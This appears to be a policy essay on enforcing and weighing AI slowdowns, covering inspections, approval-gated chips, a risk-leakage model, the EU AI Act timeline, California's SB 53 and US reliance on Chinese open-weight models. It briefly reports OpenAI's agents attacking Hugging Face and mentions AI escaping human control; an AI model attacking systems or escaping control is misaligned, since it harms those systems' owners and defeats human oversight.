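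Fear of sabotage could persuade governments to accept inspections, since a rival acting on an inspector's report is much less dangerous to them than one acting on a guess. But it could also persuade them to hide and fortify their projects, which would make every method of checking less effective. The proposal would therefore be safer alongside an agreement than as a substitute for one.

### How the target changes the problem

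A small country is usually the easiest to stop, because it depends on others for chips, trade and often security. A superpower could bomb a small country's data centre without fearing much retaliation, unless that country had a powerful ally. For the same reason, a superpower could abuse its position by calling a small country's ordinary AI industry a danger.

A government can use courts and police against a company, and it can put inspectors inside. The American nuclear regulator, for example, has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher guesses that if frontier research became a crime, total effort on it would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, mostly because people and investors generally obey the law. The guess is speculative and depends on a government willing to prosecute. Under an international agreement, it may also be unclear whether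 the customer, the cloud company or the government behind them is responsible for an illegal training run. Baker and colleagues would require each to report violations by the others, so that failing to report would count against it.

A nuclear power can refuse inspections, survive sanctions and answer an attack with a much worse one, so force is almost useless as a routine way to enforce rules against it. The prospect of rivals resuming development if it cheats can keep it in an agreement, as can its own fears about the technology. Detection still matters, because rivals have to discover the cheating before they can respond.

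A model that thousands of people have downloaded poses a different problem, because there is no project to find and nobody to negotiate with. If 10,000 people held a dangerous model and police found 99 percent of them, 100 would still have it. Baker and colleagues restrict their methods to large amounts of computing partly because checks on smaller amounts could reach into people's homes. Like Toner, they doubt that restrictions on a given capability can last, and they see verification mainly as a way to monitor frontier AI while society prepares. After a model has spread, governments can punish harmful uses and build defences, but they can't remove every copy.

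### The price of enforcement

The staff and paperwork need not cost much. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. Interviewing 30,000 people twice a year would take about 125 inspectors if each did ten interviews a week.

The loss of freedom could be much greater. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' computers, offices where they can't bring their own phones, sting operations, and official review of research before publication. Together, these would subject a peaceful profession to controls that governments usually reserve for people who handle state secrets. A government could use the same powers to target dissidents or learn a foreign company's secrets. Scher warns of political repression and of harm to legitimate research, since nobody can reliably predict which ideas will improve AI.

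Some methods are far less intrusive than others. A whistleblower programme needs no surveillance, and AI could review code and show a human inspector only the possible violations. As AI takes over more of the research, inspectors could watch the machines instead of the people, which raises fewer legal objections. If the United States could confirm that customers weren't using its chips for weapons, it might even loosen some rules and sell to countries it now refuses.

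Chips that run only with approval are the most effective option and the easiest to abuse, because whoever grants approval could switch off another country's AI. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to agree before anyone used this power. That protects countries that follow the rules, but it also lets the allies of a country that breaks them block a shutdown if they are among those parties.

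The greatest risk of stopping a project by force is war. Suppose bombing a nuclear power's data centre carried a 5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war. Counting only lives, the attack would make sense only if it cut the chance of an equally deadly AI catastrophe by more than 5 percentage points. If there were only a 3 percent chance that the site housed the suspected project, the attack couldn't do that, even if every such project were certain to end in disaster. If the attacker were nearly certain about the site, an attack could be justified, provided it ended the project. If each attack only delayed the project by a few months, five attacks would bring the total risk of nuclear war to about 23 percent.

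## What a slower regulated zone gains while others go faster

Using force against a hidden project can do more harm than it prevents, so a government that wants slower AI may have to accept that others will go faster. Whether its own rules are still worth having depends mostly on where the harm it fears would start.

### Where a rule has to apply

Some harms come from how people use AI in a particular place. Police arrest the wrong person because software matched the wrong photograph, an employer's program rejects every applicant over fifty, or a data centre strains a town's power and water. The people responsible operate locally, so the local government can fine them or make them stop. If a company in Abu Dhabi builds a better face-recognition system, French police still can't use it unless French law allows them to.

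Other harms cross borders. An engineered virus, a cyberattack or an AI system that has escaped human control can reach people however well their own government regulates AI. Suppose a zone has a tenth of the world's AI activity and its rules halve the harm that activity does. The zone's residents would suffer half as much as before if the harm is local, but only 5 percent less if it spreads evenly over the world. Unregulated development elsewhere could cancel that 5 percent reduction by adding the same amount of danger, but it would not weaken the protection against local harm.

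South Korea had a case of the second kind this year, when an attacker broke into several of its largest banks over a few days in late September and early October. The attacker used a Chinese security-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). South Korea has had an AI law since January, but a Korean rule for AI developers couldn't have kept a foreign open-weight model away from an attacker. A rule requiring banks to secure their software might have helped.

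A country's own rules can also cause it to lose economic or military strength relative to others, even if nobody misuses AI. This is mainly a concern about great powers. A place with a hundredth of the world's computing power won't out-produce the European Union however loose its laws are, unless it makes a breakthrough that nobody else can match.

| Harm | Where a rule must apply | How much a small pocket elsewhere weakens the protection |
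|---|---|---|
| Wrongful arrests, unfair hiring, automated welfare decisions | Where the police, employers and officials work | Hardly at all |
| Strain on local power and water | Where the data centre stands | Not at all |
| Chatbots that harm children, sexual deepfakes | Where the users are, and at app stores and payment companies | Somewhat, because users can reach foreign services |
| Cyberattacks, engineered pandemics | Wherever someone could build or misuse the model | A lot |
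| Loss of human control | Wherever someone could build the system | Possibly completely |
| Lost economic or military strength | In rival powers, through an agreement | Little, without a breakthrough |

Online services for children are an intermediate case. A determined teenager can find a foreign chatbot that doesn't comply with the rules, but the harm to that teenager doesn't spread to the others. If four in five teenagers stay with the safer service, the rule still protects them.

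### A leakage model

For harms that cross borders, the zone's government needs to know how much of the activity it stops will reappear elsewhere. The model below illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose the world's frontier AI activity is 100 units, each carrying one point of risk. The zone's rules remove 15 units, but 6 of them (40 percent) reappear in places with looser rules, where each unit carries 1.5 points of risk. Those 6 units add 9 points to the remaining 85, for a total of 94. World risk therefore falls by 6 points, whereas it would have fallen by 15 if no activity had reappeared elsewhere.

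In general, if the rules remove *R* points of risk, a share *L* of the activity leaks, and leaked activity is *ρ* times as risky, then world risk falls by

*R*(1 − *Lρ*).

The rules lower world risk only if *Lρ* is below 1. With *R* at 15, other values give these results:

| Share that leaks | Equally risky elsewhere | 1.5 times as risky | 3 times as risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Falls by 13.5 | Falls by 12.8 | Falls by 10.5 |
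| 40% | Falls by 9 | Falls by 6 | Rises by 3 |
| 70% | Falls by 4.5 | Rises by 0.8 | Rises by 16.5 |
| 100% | No change | Rises by 7.5 | Rises by 30 |

Rules can therefore backfire, but only if a lot of AI development leaks or the place it moves to is much more dangerous. If AI leaked at the 12 percent rate that economists predicted on average for carbon emissions, the new location would have to be more than eight times as dangerous as the old one for a rule to backfire. AI could easily leak more than carbon does, though, especially under a rule as costly as a halt.

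The formula includes only the activity that the rules remove, but many rules are meant to make the remaining activity safer. If 30 units stay in the zone and the rules make them 10 percent less risky, risk would fall by another 3 points, enough to offset the 3-point rise in the table's second row.

The model's worst fault may be that it leaves out speed. It measures risk at one moment, so it can't be used to distinguish dangers that the rules prevented from dangers that they postponed. Postponing a danger has little value unless researchers use the time to make AI safer.

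It also leaves out who leads. Removing 15 units from the most careful company at the frontier could put a careless one in the lead, and the total would still fall. Adding up risks also works only while they are small. If five developers each had a 50 percent chance of causing a global disaster, stopping one would lower the chance of at least one disaster only from 97 to 94 percent.

If one country slows down, a rival that was hurrying out of fear might slow down too, or a rival that sees a chance to get ahead might speed up. Either effect could be larger than the leakage, and nobody has measured either one for AI.

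### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the largest attempt so far at a slower regulated zone. It applies in stages, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which its authors updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and enforcement |
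| December 2, 2026 | Bans added this year |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring and policing |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The EU postponed the last two stages of the AI Act this year, through the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the Act, which is much easier than proving compliance from the wording of the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out only this October.

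The same law also made the Act stricter in places. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes that the law expanded restrictions on sexual deepfakes of people who haven't consented and on AI-generated images of child abuse.

By the classification above, the EU has postponed some of the rules it could best enforce alone. Its duties for general-purpose models, including the most powerful ones, are already in force, even though they deal partly with dangers that can start anywhere.

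Delay also means that nobody can yet measure what the high-risk rules cost. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 each for some systems. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026) gives a figure of about €29,300 per system per year. That would be 7 percent of revenue for a start-up earning €400,000 a year, but negligible for a large bank. So the burden falls mostly on small companies, few of which build anything near the frontier.

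The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act regulates too much and that its requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), she calls this year's changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels has only gained time. Uncertainty also burdens companies, as Apple and Meta complained, and moving a deadline by sixteen months doesn't make regulation easier to predict.

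The evidence is better for an older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which tightened privacy rules in 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the law led about a third of them to leave and that the number of new apps then fell by half. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) found that European technology start-ups raised less money than American ones after the law took effect. Neither study puts a value on the privacy that Europeans gained, but both suggest that a broad rule can remove many small products, including ones that lawmakers had no wish to stop.

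### States, towns and a proposed national ban

California took a different approach with its frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, large developers must publish a safety framework every year. The bill's text, posted by the law firm Sidley, also requires them to send the state's emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. That office also takes reports of serious safety incidents from developers and the public.

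SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to publish these, and gives officials some power to check. This doesn't slow anyone down much, and its purpose is mostly to collect evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposed the approach, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the problem it addresses. A government may be stuck with bad rules if it acts too early, but may leave people exposed if it waits.

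New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. It is harder to say whether the laws have made companies more careful. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while SB 53 was in force, which at least shows that disclosure alone doesn't prevent accidents.

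In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Under the resulting recommendations, the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing both during training and before release (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build its own successors. In late November, Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (2026) reported that Newsom wanted legislators to act within a month.

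A cap of that kind is meant for a danger that crosses borders, so by the earlier reasoning a single state should have little effect on it. But several of the world's leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, so in the leakage model its *R* could be larger than that of most countries. *L* could be large too, since a company can run the same experiments in a Texas data centre. A useful cap would therefore have to cover what the company does in other states.

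The federal government could also overrule the states on AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described one such plan in June. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override state AI laws but let the federal government block unsafe models. That trade might be good for people who fear cross-border harms, since a national rule is harder to escape, but it would be worse for people who rely on a state law against a local harm that Congress has ignored.

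Towns can regulate data centres. Singapore, which is short of land and power, stopped approving new ones from 2019 to 2022. Many developers built across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, instead. The pause protected Singapore's grid, as intended, but Johor had to supply the power and water. A pause like this does almost nothing to prevent dangerous AI.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is at the other extreme. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September, and Congress has not passed it. According to the magazine Reason (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress.

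In the leakage model, if the full ban removed 60 of the world's 100 units and 20 percent of that leaked to places 1.5 times as risky, world risk would fall by 42 points. But the model leaves out that Chinese companies would soon be building the most dangerous systems, since America's lead over China seldom exceeds a year. The ban's value would depend on what American diplomats did before China caught up.

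### How outside models enter a market

Rules that slow a zone's own developers don't necessarily slow its users, who can turn to models built elsewhere. In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into why American companies use Chinese AI models. The United States leads China at the frontier, so it isn't itself a slower regulated zone. But its developers had left a gap in the market for cheap models that a company can download and adapt, and Chinese developers filled it. A zone whose rules created a similar gap could expect outside developers to fill it too.

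The companies had ordinary reasons. DoorDash's technology chief said in July that a model from Moonshot AI was "better quality" at a "cheaper cost," Fortune (2026) reported. Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Another version summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

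Neither company had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one, so the trade is almost invisible. Customs officers have nothing to inspect, and spending statistics miss it. A model can also arrive inside another product. The coding company Anysphere built its flagship Composer 2 on a Moonshot model and sold it under its own name. The public learned of the Moonshot model only when an independent developer identified it.

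The committees compare this to Huawei's telephone equipment. Congress heard a warning about the equipment in 2012, small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and the government later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a mobile network is much harder to replace than an AI model. DoorDash expected to need six months to replace one Chinese model that it had built into a larger system, but it could drop most of the others almost at once. Running a model on American servers also greatly reduces the risk that customers' data will reach China.

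Dependence on future models is more worrying, because downloaded copies become outdated. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to release basic capabilities freely, review frontier ones for security, and keep the most sensitive models at home. A country that had let its own developers decline would then have to accept whatever models and terms foreign developers offered.

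Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, writes that wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements, which lead to wider use. By March, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen. CNAS (2026) adds that systems adopted this way can carry security weaknesses and the Chinese Communist Party's ideology, even if Beijing does nothing further.

A slower zone can regulate the companies that use the models, because those companies are in its territory and mostly want to stay legal. The committees propose an "AI bill of materials," a list of the models inside a product, and want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the security expert Mark Montgomery, who expects companies to keep choosing the cheaper option over the safer one. If he is right, a voluntary list won't achieve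 much, and buyers would need a legal reason to ask for it.

### What a slower zone can learn

A zone that waits can see what happens in places that go ahead. The best-known example is thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe when an American company applied to sell it in 1960. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. While she held out, doctors abroad discovered that it caused severe birth defects. The drug harmed over 10,000 children worldwide, including 17 in the United States, where patients had received it mostly as trial samples.

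Americans gained so much from waiting because the drug harmed only the families who took it. If it had caused an epidemic, Kelsey's caution would have saved far fewer people. Similarly, a country that delays using AI tutors in its schools can learn from another country's bad experience with them, but its caution would not protect it from a pandemic that began with a model built elsewhere.

Waiting is also more worthwhile when others go first, because their experience can reveal faults. Suppose an AI system for hospitals would save 1,000 lives a year in a country, but might have a hidden fault that would kill 10,000 people before anyone noticed. Waiting two years would mean 2,000 more deaths. If use elsewhere during those two years were sure to reveal any fault, waiting would be worthwhile when the chance of a fault was above 20 percent. But if every country waited, nobody would learn from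 use, and all of them would face the same question two years later. The cautious zone benefits from risks that bolder zones take, which is a bit unfair to them.

Governments copy each other's rules, as New York and Illinois have shown, so a rule that works can spread. In the leakage model, if two more zones of the same size copied the first one's rules, the 6-point reduction would grow to 18 points or more, because activity would have fewer places to go. Governments can also copy mistakes. A country that had adopted the EU's high-risk rules on the original timetable would have faced the same lack of standards.

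Some supporters hope that restraint will also bring bargaining power. A government with trained inspectors and a working law can make a rival a credible offer, since it has already shown that it can keep its side of the bargain. But a zone that slows down unconditionally can't offer that slowdown in exchange for a rival's. It could keep some leverage by making part of the slowdown conditional, for example by promising to hold its limit on training for two years and extend it only if others adopted one.

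Slower adoption might also leave a fallback. If one country's banks or hospitals came to depend on AI that turned out to be unreliable, a slower country that still had experienced staff could keep its own services running and perhaps help. This works only if the slower country's systems don't share the fault. After the House investigation, it would be rash for any government to assume it knows which models its companies are running.

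### When falling behind compounds

Regulatory caution can also harm people. British doctors could prescribe propranolol, a heart drug, for angina from the mid-1960s, but American regulators didn't approve that use until 1973. Nobody can identify the patients who suffered in between, which is one reason regulators find delay so easy. A slower zone might lose medical advances from AI in the same way, although 송 describes Europe's problem with medical AI as a gap in adoption, and postponing a rule doesn't make hospitals adopt software.

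The economic cost of a slower pace depends on how much AI adds to growth. If fast adoption raised yearly growth from 2 to 3 percent, a zone that stayed at 2 percent for ten years would end up with an economy about 9 percent smaller than it could have had. If AI raised growth to 10 percent, the zone's economy would be less than half its potential size. People who expect the first outcome can reasonably treat a slower pace as insurance, but those who expect the second would find it very expensive unless the zone could catch up later.

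Whether it could is the crux. Suppose the leaders pull *d* years further ahead each year, and the slower zone can close a share *c* of the existing gap each year by copying. If the gap is now *G* years, next year it will be

*G* + *d* − *cG*,

which settles at *d*/*c*. If the leaders gain half a year annually and the zone can copy a third of the gap, it ends up a year and a half behind and stays there. If it can copy only a tenth, it ends up five years behind. If it can't copy at all, the gap grows for ever.

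Published models make *c* large. Airbnb got much of the benefit of Alibaba's research without paying Alibaba, and a slower zone could do the same. Late adopters can sometimes skip a stage, as many African countries did when they built mobile networks without first building many landlines. Secrecy makes *c* smaller, so catching up may become more expensive if developers stop publishing their models.

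*d* could also rise if AI takes over the leaders' research and each advance helps produce the next. Profits have a similar but smaller effect, because they pay for more chips. Under these conditions, a few years' delay could become a permanent disadvantage.

Copying can't close all of the gap. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that people and organisations set the pace of AI adoption, a hospital that needs six years to reorganise around AI will need most of those six years whenever it starts. A later start may save it a year or two, because it will have better software and other hospitals' mistakes to study. A zone that wants to be able to catch up later should therefore let its organisations practise on systems whose failures would be small and local.

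Skilled people are another part of *c*, because reproducing the leaders' work requires people who understand it. Researchers who want to work at the frontier may leave a zone that has no frontier development. Their departure would also hurt regulators, who would struggle to write good rules for models that nobody in the country has ever trained, and the zone's government would have less influence over how the leaders build theirs. Keeping universities and safety laboratories well supplied with computing power would persuade some researchers to stay, though probably not those who want to build the next model.

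A zone that limits the training of new frontier models but quickly adopts existing ones gives up less growth than one that does the opposite, and it does more to reduce the dangers that cross borders. It still needs rules on use to address local harms, but these can be narrow, such as a ban on automated arrests, which costs an economy very little.

Armed forces are the hardest case, because a war might start before a slower country catches up. The EU exempted military uses from the AI Act, so its member states can adopt AI for defence as fast as they like. But if European developers have fallen behind, those states will have to get their models from an ally.
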